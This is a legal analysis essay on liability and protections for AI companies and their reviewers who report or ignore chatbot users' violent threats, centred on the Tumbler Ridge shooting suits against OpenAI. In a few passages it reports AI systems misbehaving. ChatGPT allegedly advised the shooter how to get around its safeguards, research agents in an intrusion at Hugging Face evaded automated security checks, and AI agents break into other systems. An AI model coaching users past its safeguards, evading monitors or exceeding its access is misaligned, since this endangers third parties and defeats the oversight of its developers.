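The U.S. Code's *§2258B. Limited liability for providers or domain name registrars* (2020) bars civil claims and criminal charges against the provider and "any director, officer, employee, or agent" over reporting that the law requires. They lose this protection for intentional misconduct, actual malice or some kinds of recklessness, but not for ordinary carelessness. The 2024 Act gives weaker protection to outside vendors that help the national centre handle material, and to victims who report images of themselves, because both can lose it through negligence.

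A reviewer who reports an apparent abuse image therefore has legal protection of her own, but this law doesn't cover reports of a possible school shooting. Whether ChatGPT counts as a provider is also less certain than it looks, because the definition refers to the same kinds of communication and computing service as the Stored Communications Act. If later courts turned Corley's doubt into a firm ruling, that could unsettle the child-protection rules as well.

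### Suspending an account

Section 230(c)(2) protects a service that acts "in good faith" to restrict access to material it considers violent, harassing or otherwise objectionable. The provider's own view counts, so a banned user can't win merely by persuading a jury that his messages were harmless. But in *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that the provision doesn't protect a security company that blocks a competitor's software to suppress competition.

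A chatbot service probably counts as an interactive computer service, the law's broad term for systems that give many users access to a server. It is less clear whether banning someone restricts access to "material". When a social network closes an account, other people lose access to the user's posts. Nobody else could read a banned ChatGPT user's private chats, so the ban mainly stops him from writing new ones. A court might accept that as restricting access to the chatbot's violent answers, though the wording was plainly meant for a different situation.

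The company may not need Section 230, because its terms of service usually allow it to close accounts. The provision mentions providers and users, not employees, but a banned user has little reason to sue an individual reviewer when the company has the money and the power to restore the account.

Neither protection extends from the ban to the police call. In June 2025, OpenAI was on firm legal ground when it closed the Tumbler Ridge account and on less certain ground if it called the police, so any lawyers who looked only at the company's legal exposure would have preferred the ban. (The risk of being sued for staying silent complicates that choice, but it belongs to a different body of law.)

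### Stopping an agent and warning its victim

An on-call engineer who pauses her employer's test run is unlikely to need legal protection, because no outsider has a right to have the test continue. A researcher who loses a night's work can complain to a manager but probably couldn't sue. The legal risk is greater when the agent is working for a customer. If a hospital's billing agent is stopped on the last day of the month, the hospital might claim that the AI company broke its contract, and an honest mistake is usually not a defence. The contract can address this by allowing the company to suspend an agent it suspects of breaking into other systems.

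It is legally easier to warn the owner of a system the AI agent has entered than the delay over the Medicare portal might suggest. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act allows a private company to give another a "cyber threat indicator", such as the method an intruder used or a weakness it found. Nobody can sue the company for sharing it in line with the Act. The definition of a private entity includes officers, employees and agents, so the protection also covers the engineer who sends the warning. The Act has no separate good-faith test, but the company must share the indicator for a cybersecurity purpose and first remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat.

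The protection can lapse because Congress gave the Act an expiry date. The Act expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it that November only until 30 January 2026. Since then the protection has depended on further renewals, so a lawyer has to check whether the Act is in force on the day of the warning.

The Act would not have covered OpenAI's email to Services Australia in any case, because its definition of the bodies that companies may share with excludes foreign governments. The emergency exception also excludes them. The Act also doesn't protect a company from a lawsuit over the break-in itself. If an agent copies a payroll firm's files, the AI company can't be sued for sending the warning, but the payroll firm learns from the warning whom to sue for the theft. The Act therefore won't reassure a company that delays a warning for that reason.

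### The bank model

Banks have the broadest safe harbour for reporting customers. Under 31 U.S.C. 5318(g)(3), a bank that tells the government about a possible violation of the law "shall not be liable to any person" for doing so. The protection extends to any director, officer, employee or agent who makes the report or requires someone else to make it, so it covers a junior analyst as well as the compliance officer above her. It bars claims under contracts and under federal and state law, and the customer can't sue over not being told about the report.

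The statute does not mention good faith, and courts have split over whether it requires it. In *Lopez v. First Union* (1997), the Eleventh Circuit considered a claim that a bank had given federal agents a customer's account information without proper grounds. It held that, to be protected, the bank needed a good-faith suspicion that someone might have broken the law. Two years later, in *Lee v. Bankers Trust*, the Second Circuit considered a former employee's claim that the bank had defamed him in a report. It found no good-faith requirement in the statute's text and noted that Congress had dropped one from an earlier draft.

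Under *Lee*, a judge can dismiss the case without considering the analyst's motives. This gives an honest analyst more certainty, but it also protects one who reports her former husband out of spite. Under *Lopez*, the former husband can sue, but any other customer can also allege bad faith, and an analyst who did nothing wrong may have to hand over her emails to prove it.

The same choice would be harder to justify for chatbots. A bank report usually concerns transactions, while a ChatGPT user may have written about his depression, his marriage and what he would like to do to his boss. *Lee*'s rule would let a company give all of that to the police without having to defend its reasons. Requiring honest suspicion, which a judge can examine early on the written record, seems worth the extra litigation.

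### The employee under an ambiguous instruction

If somebody does sue, ordinary American law makes an employer liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work. That gives an injured user a richer defendant, but the user can usually sue the employee as well.

In California, Labor Code section 2802 shifts most of that cost back to the employer. The employer must cover an employee's necessary losses that result directly from doing her job or obeying its directions, even unlawful ones, unless she believed at the time that they were unlawful. She therefore may have to show that she was doing her job, but not that her judgement was correct. An employer can't make her sign this right away.

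If central policy tells reviewers to refer "credible" threats and a reviewer reads that ambiguous word broadly, she is still doing what her employer hired her to do. If the rules don't cover the case, she can't claim to be following an instruction, but she can argue that dealing with unforeseen alerts is one of her duties. Her position is weakest when the company reserves police referrals for its lawyers and she calls the police herself at 3 a.m. because none of the lawyers answers. She might say that an emergency left her no choice, but her employer could reply that calling the police was not part of her job.

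When two rules conflict, asking a superior which to follow protects a reviewer better than choosing between them herself, even if she chooses well. A written answer counts as a direction from her employer, and section 2802 requires the employer to cover her losses from obeying it unless she believes it is unlawful. The employer therefore has a financial reason to settle such conflicts in central policy before a reviewer has to deal with them at night.

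Indemnity can cover the employee's legal fees, but it can't keep her name out of the court papers or spare her two years of worry. Section 2802 also doesn't stop the company from firing her, which retaliation law governs.

It may also leave out many reviewers. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action alleging that outside companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations without users' consent. If that is right, a reviewer's employer may be a contractor rather than OpenAI, and may not be in California. Her protection would depend on another state's or country's law and on a contract between the two companies that she has probably never seen.

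### Canada and the European Union

Canada's federal privacy law for business, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), has two provisions that would cover a police referral. A company may, on its own initiative, give a government institution information that the company reasonably believes relates to a past or imminent crime. It may also give personal information to anyone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. If it uses the emergency provision, it must notify the person whose information it shared in writing without delay.

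That notice protects an innocent user, who learns what the company said about him and can complain, but it could also warn a guilty user before the police arrive. A company worried about this would prefer the crime provision, which doesn't require notice but does require reasonable grounds for believing a crime is involved, so an honest hunch is not enough. Both PIPEDA provisions remove the need for consent, but unlike the American bank law, neither gives the company or its employees general immunity from lawsuits.

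British Columbia has its own privacy law and a commissioner to enforce it. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI is challenging in court the commissioner's order to produce documents about the shooter's use of ChatGPT. In California, OpenAI cited the province's privacy law as a reason to keep the shooter's chats secret. Corley called this a "vague reference" and noted that nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest in the material.

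In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company process personal data when this is necessary to protect someone's "vital interests", which in practice means their life or physical safety. A company that discloses data on this ground has to show that the disclosure was necessary. An honest mistake is not itself a defence, although regulators consider intent and negligence when they set a fine. For health data, the vital-interests ground applies only if the person concerned can't give consent, and someone making threats usually can. If he describes his psychiatric history along with his plans in a chat, the company may therefore need another legal basis to disclose that history, or may have to leave it out.

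Article 18 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Suspicion is a low threshold, much lower than OpenAI's standard of "imminent and credible". It is unsettled whether a chatbot that stores conversations counts as a hosting service.

Under the DSA, hosting services can avoid liability for illegal material that users store with them, as long as they don't know about it. Companies feared that they would lose this protection by looking for such material. Under Article 7, they don't lose it by searching in good faith and with care. This removes a reason not to look at users' conversations, but it does not protect anyone who tells the police about what they find.

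### A referral that turns out to be wrong

In a hypothetical case, a reviewer in San Francisco, employed directly by an AI company, reads a flagged chat on a Wednesday. In it, a man in Ohio writes that he has a rifle and that his old warehouse "won't open on Friday". Under the written rule, she must escalate "credible and imminent" threats, so she passes the chat to the escalation officer, who agrees and sends it to the local police. Officers search the man's flat in front of his neighbours. He is writing a crime novel and owns no gun. His landlord asks him to leave, and the man sues the company and the reviewer.

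Suppose first that the Stored Communications Act applies. The emergency exception is available because the Ohio police are a governmental entity. A judge would probably find that a reasonable company could have seen an emergency on Wednesday, because the chat mentioned a weapon, a place and a day. The empty flat would not change that, just as the state judge's finding did not change the outcome for Verizon. The company would then have a complete defence to the privacy claim and any defamation claim, and the reviewer would be protected too.

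The company's belief would look much less reasonable if the man had pasted in two chapters of the novel earlier the same day and the reviewer had them on her screen. If she read them but left them out of her summary, the escalation officer may have been reasonable in believing her while the company as a whole was not. A court would have to decide whether a company can rely on one employee's ignorance of what another knew. *Alexander* does not settle that question, because Verizon relied on somebody outside the company.

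If the Act does not apply, the man has no federal claim and the company has no federal defence, but he can still sue under state law. If California's law governs the case, the company and the reviewer can rely on the privilege for reports to the police unless he proves that they knew the report was false or were reckless about whether it was true. The reviewer was probably careless rather than reckless in overlooking the chapters, so she would keep the privilege. If she saw them and sent the chat anyway because she disliked the man's politics, she should lose it.

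Section 2802 would cover her legal costs in every version except perhaps the last, since pursuing a private grudge is not part of her job. Both her legal protection and her indemnity depend heavily on a record of what she read and why it worried her, and even three sentences written on Wednesday would help her more than any account she gave after the search.

If the man had lived in Vancouver, the result could have been quite different. The company would have had to either find another exception before sending the chat to Canadian police or go through the FBI. It would also have had to satisfy Canadian privacy law.

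### Whether to write a new safe harbour

The usual argument for a new law is that fear of lawsuits keeps people quiet. The threshold arithmetic partly supports this. Fear of blame made the invented reviewer escalate only above a 10% probability of danger. If fear of being sued accounted for half of her reluctance to raise a false alarm, full immunity would lower her threshold to about 5%. She would report more, but her threshold would still be roughly 25 times the 0.2% her organisation wanted. The rest of her caution comes from her manager, and Congress can't remove that by law.

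OpenAI's record gives reason to doubt that fear of legal liability was the main obstacle to its police referrals. Referrals rose steeply without any new immunity, and lawsuits were not the main objection in press accounts of the company's earlier debates. Those accounts may be incomplete, and a company criticized for not reporting has other reasons to start. But if Congress had passed a safe harbour in early 2026, people would have credited it with the increase.

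The harm to privacy is easier to see. American police generally need a warrant from a judge to read someone's stored messages, but no judge is involved when a company volunteers them in an emergency. If users couldn't sue, a friendly detective could ask a company to take another look at a certain user and receive his chats an hour later. Alexander at least kept his phone records out of his criminal trial. An innocent user who is never charged has no trial at which to exclude evidence, so a civil claim may be his only way to challenge what the company did.

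Immunity could also encourage the over-reporting that Takáts modelled in banks, and make review less careful. A company that cannot be held liable for reporting can save money by having staff spend less time on each chat. This would mostly harm users whose fiction, jokes or illness look like threats to a hurried reviewer.

Existing proposals mostly address other problems. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue or ban outside researchers who test their systems in good faith. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of AI if the developers disclosed enough about their models. Neither would protect a reviewer who calls the police. After the Mother Jones report on the Tumbler Ridge chats, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki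 Sharma, asked the federal government for Criminal Code changes to create a "clearer pathway" for holding people and companies accountable for AI, according to CityNews' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026). Those changes would add liability, which might later make a safe harbour more attractive to companies.

A narrow law would be easier to justify than a broad one. The strongest case is for protecting the individual reviewer, as the child-exploitation and bank laws already do, unless she knew that the report was false or was reckless about whether it was true. She didn't write the criteria and can't afford a lawsuit. The company should have to show that its belief was reasonable and that it sent only the messages the police needed, because it designed the process and can pay for mistakes. Congress could also settle whether the Stored Communications Act covers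 AI companies, and let them warn foreign police in an emergency. Those two changes would probably help more than immunity in another case like Tumbler Ridge.

For agent alerts, the useful protection would cover companies that warn victims promptly. If a company tells a victim that one of its agents has broken into the victim's systems, a law could stop the victim from using the warning itself as proof of fault, while leaving the logs available as evidence. The company would then gain less by waiting for complete information. The law should still require the company to pay for the damage its agent did.

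Any safe harbour for acting on alerts should require a count of the mistakes made under it. The Stored Communications Act already requires the attorney general to tell Congress each year how many accounts the Justice Department received emergency disclosures about. The report must also summarise the grounds for disclosure in cases that the department closed without charges. If a similar duty had covered OpenAI's referrals, the public would know more about how many ended without charges. But the existing duty applies only to the Justice Department, so it doesn't cover referrals to local police, such as one about a threat against an Ohio warehouse.

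## Liability for not acting, and protection for staff who object

A reviewer who sends the police to the wrong flat may have a defence under the laws on emergency disclosure. A reviewer who dismisses a real threat may not be liable at all, because in most of the United States people have no general duty to protect a stranger from somebody else. For example, if a train passenger overhears a man planning an attack and does nothing, the victims can't sue her for it. The families of Tumbler Ridge want the courts to treat OpenAI differently from that passenger.

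### Tarasoff and its limits

American courts make exceptions to this rule. A defendant may owe a duty if it helped create the danger, took on the job of protecting people, or had a special relationship with the victim or the dangerous person. The best-known case involving a special relationship is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976.

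In the summer of 1969 a student, Prosenjit Poddar, told his psychologist at the university hospital in Berkeley that he meant to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. Officers questioned him, found him rational and let him go. The head of psychiatry then told his staff to do nothing more to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her that October.

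The court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim once he decides that a patient is a serious danger to her, or should have decided so by the standards of his profession. He might do so by warning her, telling the police or taking other steps. The campus police owed Tarasoff no such duty, because they had no special relationship with her or with Poddar. This part of the ruling gets less attention, but it is useful to OpenAI because the officers had looked into a threat, judged it harmless and closed the case.

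Judges and legislators later narrowed the therapist's duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a boy who had said he would kill a young child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The California Supreme Court found no duty to warn, because the boy had not threatened a particular child. Under California Civil Code section 43.92, first enacted in 1985, a psychotherapist is liable for failing to protect others only if the patient communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a "reasonably identifiable victim or victims". A therapist who then makes reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police has met the duty.

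If a court held OpenAI to exactly this standard, the victims' families might well lose. By the shooter's own later description, the chats that OpenAI flagged in June 2025 named a famous shopping mall. A mall's customers on some unstated day are hard to call reasonably identifiable, and the people she killed were somewhere else. A licensed therapist who had heard the same things might well owe the families nothing.

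But section 43.92 protects only psychotherapists. If OpenAI persuades a judge that it isn't one, it avoids the *Tarasoff* duty but also loses the statutory limits. If the judge then found a duty on some other basis, that duty could be broader than a therapist's.

There is also some evidence that duties to warn can backfire. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) and estimated that laws obliging therapists to warn raised homicides by about 5%, perhaps because dangerous patients avoided treatment or stopped confiding in their therapists. States differ in many other ways, so one estimate isn't conclusive. But a duty to warn could easily backfire with chatbots too, because a user who fears a police report can switch to a model that runs on their own computer, where no company sees what they write.

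### When a company chooses to look

OpenAI scanned the conversations, trained people to read them and had them assess this user. The plaintiffs' lawyers can argue that a company that takes on such work must do it carefully, just as a passer-by who starts to rescue a swimmer may not tow him into deeper water and leave him there.

California courts accept a version of this argument, taken from the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. Someone who undertakes to protect others is liable for doing it carelessly if the carelessness increased the danger, if somebody relied on the protection, or if they had taken over a duty that another party owed to the victims.

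None of these fits the June decision well. The families could say that the ban increased the danger by alerting the user, but OpenAI would answer that the town was no worse off than if nobody had read the chats. Probably nobody in Tumbler Ridge relied on OpenAI's reviewers, especially as the company published its description of police referrals two months after the decision. It is also hard to name anyone whose duty to the victims OpenAI had taken over. The argument would be stronger today because OpenAI now tells the public that it notifies law enforcement. A school that received a threat and left it to OpenAI because of that promise would have a much better claim.

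The argument also makes a careful company easier to sue than an indifferent one. American law faced a similar problem with online services in the 1990s. In 1991 a federal judge held that CompuServe, an early online service, was not liable for a defamatory publication it carried but had not reviewed. Four years later a New York judge held that a rival, Prodigy, could be liable for a user's post, largely because it moderated its message boards. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 partly to undo the Prodigy ruling, so that services would not be punished for trying to moderate their sites.

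### The claims in the Tumbler Ridge suits

Cia Edmonds filed the first suit in March 2026, in the Supreme Court of British Columbia. Her daughter, Maya Gebala, had survived bullet wounds to the head and neck. Edmonds alleged that ChatGPT gave the shooter "information, guidance and assistance" in planning the attack (Patriquin, 2026, *Mother of 12-year-old Tumbler Ridge shooting victim sues OpenAI*). Seven suits followed in California in April, including one on Maya's behalf. By November there were 41, from survivors, families, the school district and the province.

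Some of their claims concern the failure to call the police. Others concern what ChatGPT told the shooter, and include the charge that OpenAI aided and abetted the attack. According to Global News, Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT had advised her on how to get around its safeguards to obtain information about violent scenarios. Judge Corley wrote in her order of 3 December that a "central issue" was how the chatbot responded to someone who called herself a minor with mental-health problems, CityNews reports.

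The second group of claims mostly avoids the difficulty with strangers. In California a business must use reasonable care in its own activities, and an injured person can sue over those activities without a special relationship. If the families won on this ground, the June decision would serve as supporting evidence that the company knew how this user was behaving. The case would not depend on whether anyone should have called the police.

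The defendants are OpenAI and Altman. No published account mentions a suit against a reviewer, and the plaintiffs have good reasons not to bring one. Reviewers can't pay damages on this scale, and if two of them recommended telling the police, as the plaintiffs say, they would be the families' most valuable witnesses. Altman's own liability probably depends on what he did in June 2025, which is why the allegation that he ratified the decision matters so much. A chief executive is not normally liable for an employee's carelessness just because he runs the company.

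In *Tarasoff*, the victim's parents sued the psychologist, the psychiatrists and the police officers by name, along with the university. Plaintiffs may therefore also sue a conversation reviewer personally, particularly one who dismissed the alert.

### OpenAI's replies

According to Infobae, Mark Stacey, the husband of one of the victims, invoked the therapist's duty to protect on 29 October, and OpenAI and Altman responded in a filing on 18 November that neither they nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*, also describes OpenAI's argument that it should not have to meet a therapist's standard for warning the authorities.

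OpenAI is right about the licence, but *Tarasoff* did not rest on a licence alone. The court also relied on the therapist's relationship with a dangerous patient and his professional skill at judging danger. The families can argue that the shooter confided in ChatGPT over thousands of messages and that OpenAI employed people to assess threats. The weakness in this comparison is that the therapist who treated Poddar also heard his threat, whereas the shooter talked to software and never to OpenAI's trained staff.

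The company also denied that it had any duty to tell the police. There is generally no such duty, so the plaintiffs have to show why that rule does not apply.

Its third argument, that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, could have much wider effects. Miller (2026) wrote in *US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle* that the suits filed in April could let American courts decide definitively whether such conversations are protected speech. In 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, another federal judge, in Florida, declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Even if chatbot output is speech, the First Amendment's protection has limits. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher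 had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help criminals.

Free speech is a defence to claims about what ChatGPT wrote, but it doesn't easily answer the families' claim over the failure to call the police.

OpenAI's lawyers also called ChatGPT a dynamic online service, not a tangible "product". This matters because the maker of a defective product can be liable in California even if it was careful. They pointed out that the account's use fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November. That drop makes it harder to blame the chatbot for the final planning before the attack, but it doesn't weaken the claim about June, when a police visit might have prevented what followed.

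### California or British Columbia

OpenAI has asked Judge Corley to dismiss the cases so that the plaintiffs can sue in British Columbia. An American judge may do this when a foreign court can hear the case properly and is much more convenient for the witnesses and the public. OpenAI argues that police officers, mental-health workers and school officials are in British Columbia, and that a California court can't compel them to testify (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). It also argues that the cases raise questions about the province's own institutions, including its policing and firearms rules (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026).

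According to Capriel (2026), the province replies that the most important evidence, the chat logs and the company's internal review records, is in the United States. Each side is right about some of the evidence. Finding out who overruled the investigators requires questioning people at OpenAI, while the witnesses who know whether the police would have acted are in Canada. OpenAI's appeal to British Columbia's interests is less convincing because British Columbia is itself suing in California.

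Money probably matters as well. Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering at roughly half a million Canadian dollars, adjusted for inflation, while juries in the United States can award far more. In return, OpenAI seems willing to give up significant protection under the First Amendment, which a court in British Columbia would not apply.

It would also start from different precedents. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the hosts of a private party owed no duty of care to a woman whom a drunk guest injured on his way home. But the court left room for such duties on commercial enterprises with responsibilities to the public, and the families could try to apply that description to OpenAI. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the court let a psychiatrist reveal a defendant's plan to attack sex workers in one part of Vancouver, although the conversation was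 legally privileged. There had to be a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, and the harm had to be serious and imminent. This test is close to OpenAI's "credible and imminent" standard, but the ruling only permitted disclosure and did not require it.

Infobae reports that Corley will hear the forum motion on 17 December. She was also due to hear a request by Dow Jones, publisher of The Wall Street Journal, to open the records, but her order of 3 December made that unnecessary. According to Infobae, the order gave the parties until 8 December to file fuller versions of their complaints. If she sends the cases to Canada, she may never have to decide whether OpenAI had a duty. If she keeps them, that question remains open, and she may first have to decide whether California or British Columbia law governs it.

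### Companies that look and companies that don't

If a court ruled that OpenAI had no duty, every chatbot company would be equally safe from suits over a missed referral, whether or not it employed reviewers. OpenAI would still have reasons to keep its reviewers, because it has apologized to a grieving town and a minister has summoned it. A small company that has not drawn government attention might decide that reviewers are an expense with no legal benefit.

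Suppose two companies each have a user who is planning a shooting. One employs fifty reviewers, and one of them dismisses the chat. The other employs none. If a court ruled that the duty to act depends on undertaking review, or on actually knowing about the threat, the victims could sue only the first company. That company could respond by reviewing better, but it could also let software ban violent users without any person reading what they wrote, which would reduce its duty because it would know less about the threats.

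If the duty covered threats that a company should have known about, the second company could not avoid liability so easily. Judges would then have to decide how much scanning is enough for a service with millions of users, and users would lose a lot of privacy whatever the judges decided. A company unsure of the standard would probably over-report, like the banks in Takáts's model, and send in anything that looked violent.

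If the families won their claims about what ChatGPT said, that would also affect both companies, giving them a reason to change the chatbot's answers. This would do less damage to privacy because they can change the answers without reading anyone's conversations. It would not help when a user reveals a plan and the chatbot responds appropriately.

Legislators could avoid rewarding companies for ignorance more easily than judges can, because one law can both require large services to review flagged threats and define what they must report. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the case shows the risk of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. American states and the European Union have passed laws on AI incidents, but those laws do not impose that requirement.

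### Laws that require incident reports

| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline | Does it cover an internal research model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Death or injury from a model's escape from control or from stolen or altered model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, if the model is large enough |
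| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | Critical safety incidents, with definitions close to California's | 72 hours | Probably |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, including death and serious harm to health, property or the environment | Without undue delay | Doubtful if the company never markets it |
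| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems on the EU market | The same serious incidents | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No |

Illinois's SB 315 also deals with incidents at frontier developers, so a company's lawyers may have to compare three state definitions after one escape. Article 73 will have little effect for now, because the EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems.

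These laws would have required little or nothing in the cases that have caused the most trouble. Most of their requirements apply only after harm has happened, whereas a reviewer deciding on a referral is trying to prevent harm. California's 24-hour rule, which resembles a duty to warn, applies only after a critical safety incident has occurred, and a user describing a shooting to a chatbot is not such an incident. SB 53, which contains the rule, was also not in force in June 2025.

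The Hugging Face intrusion is a harder case. It injured nobody, so only SB 53's deception trigger could apply. Under that trigger, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get round its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. According to The Next Web, METR and Redwood Research found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies. OpenAI could argue that the agents were misbehaving inside a hacking test. The better reading is that the test was designed to elicit hacking, not evasion of OpenAI's own monitors. A lawyer could still dispute whether the risk was catastrophic, which in California law means that an incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over a billion dollars' damage.

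California's law applies whether or not the model was on the market, because it defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. It is less certain that the European duty applies. The Next Web argues that the duty under Article 55 begins when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI says the main driver of the intrusion was a research model that it never released. If a marketed model also took part, the company might have to report that model's share of the harm.

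The EU's voluntary code of practice makes "without undue delay" more specific for the companies that have signed it, including OpenAI. Its deadlines for a first report range from two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days.

All these duties fall on the company, but front-line staff may trigger the deadline. California counts 15 days from when the developer discovers the incident, and courts often treat what employees learn in the course of their work as known to their employer. An on-call engineer could therefore start the 15 days without realising it. If her finding didn't reach the incident leaders, as happened with the message board in June, the deadline could pass before anyone senior knew about it. New York's governor described the RAISE Act's 72 hours as running from when a company determines that an incident has occurred. That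 gives the company more time to investigate, but also a reason to delay the determination.

The reports go to governments. Under SB 53, companies send them to California's Office of Emergency Services, and they are exempt from the state's public records law, so a company could file on time and still say nothing to the firm that its agent broke into. The Next Web reports that Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, wants a law requiring companies to publish records of what engineers asked and what the agents did. A victim would learn much more from those records than from a confidential filing, but publishing them would also help anyone hoping to copy the attack.

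In Canada, the federal government was considering regulating chatbots under its online safety laws when the first Californian suits were filed in April, according to The Logic. Legislators there already have a precedent for a duty to report in a 2011 law, which requires internet services to notify the police if they have reasonable grounds to believe that someone is using the service to commit a child pornography offence. The law does not require them to search for such material, and it protects those who report in good faith. A duty to report threats of violence would be harder to write, because reviewers can usually recognise an abuse image but may not be able to tell whether the writer of a threat means it.

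### A reviewer who disagrees

The staff who reportedly wanted to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge account lost the argument. If one of them had kept objecting, her protection would have depended on what she said, whom she told and what her job was.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who answers agent alerts probably qualifies, but a person who reads violent chats may not, and contractors do not. A covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or a colleague with power to investigate. She must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. If she sues and shows that her report contributed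 to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

The law's subject matter excludes most user alerts. The attack in Tumbler Ridge killed eight people and injured about two dozen, well below the 50 that California's definition requires. An older and broader law, Labor Code section 1102.5, protects any Californian employee who reports what she reasonably believes to be a breach of a statute or regulation. It would not obviously help either, because no statute required OpenAI to call the police, and a reviewer can be right that the company is making a terrible decision without having anything illegal to report.

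New York's general whistleblower law is more generous, covering employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if the employer has broken no law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would extend similar protection nationally to employees and contractors who report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger from AI. Congress does not appear to have passed it, and if the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

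In the European Union, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as staff. The person reporting must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true, and an employer who punishes someone after a report has to prove that the report was not the reason. The directive also protects people from some lawsuits over the report, such as defamation claims. But the breach has to be one of EU law, so a reviewer in Dublin, like one in San Francisco, is not protected if she only thinks that her manager misjudged a user.

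OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, covers more disagreements than any of these statutes. It defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society, and gives misuse and inadequate safeguards as examples. Good faith means a reasonable belief that the concern needs further attention. The policy forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolation, but does not count "honest feedback or performance management" as retaliation. It also covers contractors, who should go to their own employer first unless the matter is an emergency or involves OpenAI's employees.

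OpenAI handles misconduct reports and safety concerns differently. A misconduct report can lead to a formal investigation, and OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and give an update within 30. For a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people made the decision and had enough information. It may pass the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation and gives no deadline for it.

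A reviewer might therefore get quite a different response depending on how she describes the same event. If she writes that her manager wrongly judged that a threat was not imminent, she has raised a safety concern, and the team may reply that the manager was entitled to decide. If she writes that he knew the threat met the written threshold and ignored it, she has alleged an intentional policy violation, which counts as misconduct. She should make that allegation only if she reasonably believes it, but many reviewers would not know how much their wording could affect the response.

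The policy lets staff go to an outside authority without telling OpenAI, and its list of authorities includes law enforcement agencies. A reviewer would take a risk by reading this as permission to call the police about a user, because the section is about reporting concerns such as unlawful conduct or safety failures, and elsewhere the policy lists improper handling of user data as misconduct. She would take less risk by telling the California attorney general that OpenAI keeps ignoring credible threats than by giving a local officer a copy of one user's chats.

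Journalists and outside researchers do not count as authorities. The policy lists media leaks and unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, which is roughly what OpenAI accused the three fired researchers of. Its European Union appendix allows public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as when someone reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

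### One restored account

A ban on retaliation does little for a reviewer who made the wrong decision, as *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation*, a lawsuit filed in San Francisco in April 2026, shows. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) quotes the complaint, whose claims no court had tested. According to the complaint, OpenAI's software flagged a man for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity in August 2025 and closed his account. The next day a human reviewer allegedly decided this was a mistake and restored the account, although the man's chats named people he was stalking, including the plaintiff, his former girlfriend. She reported him to OpenAI in November, and says the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing more. Police arrested him in January 2026, and he faced charges that included communicating bomb threats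 and assault with a deadly weapon.

If the reviewer had honestly misread the chats and later told the compliance team that reviewers have too little time for each case, OpenAI's policy would forbid her managers to punish her for saying so. The company could still discipline her for the mistake itself, as long as the complaint was not the real reason. The policy also does not bind the former girlfriend, who could sue over the restored account and could try to sue the reviewer as well.

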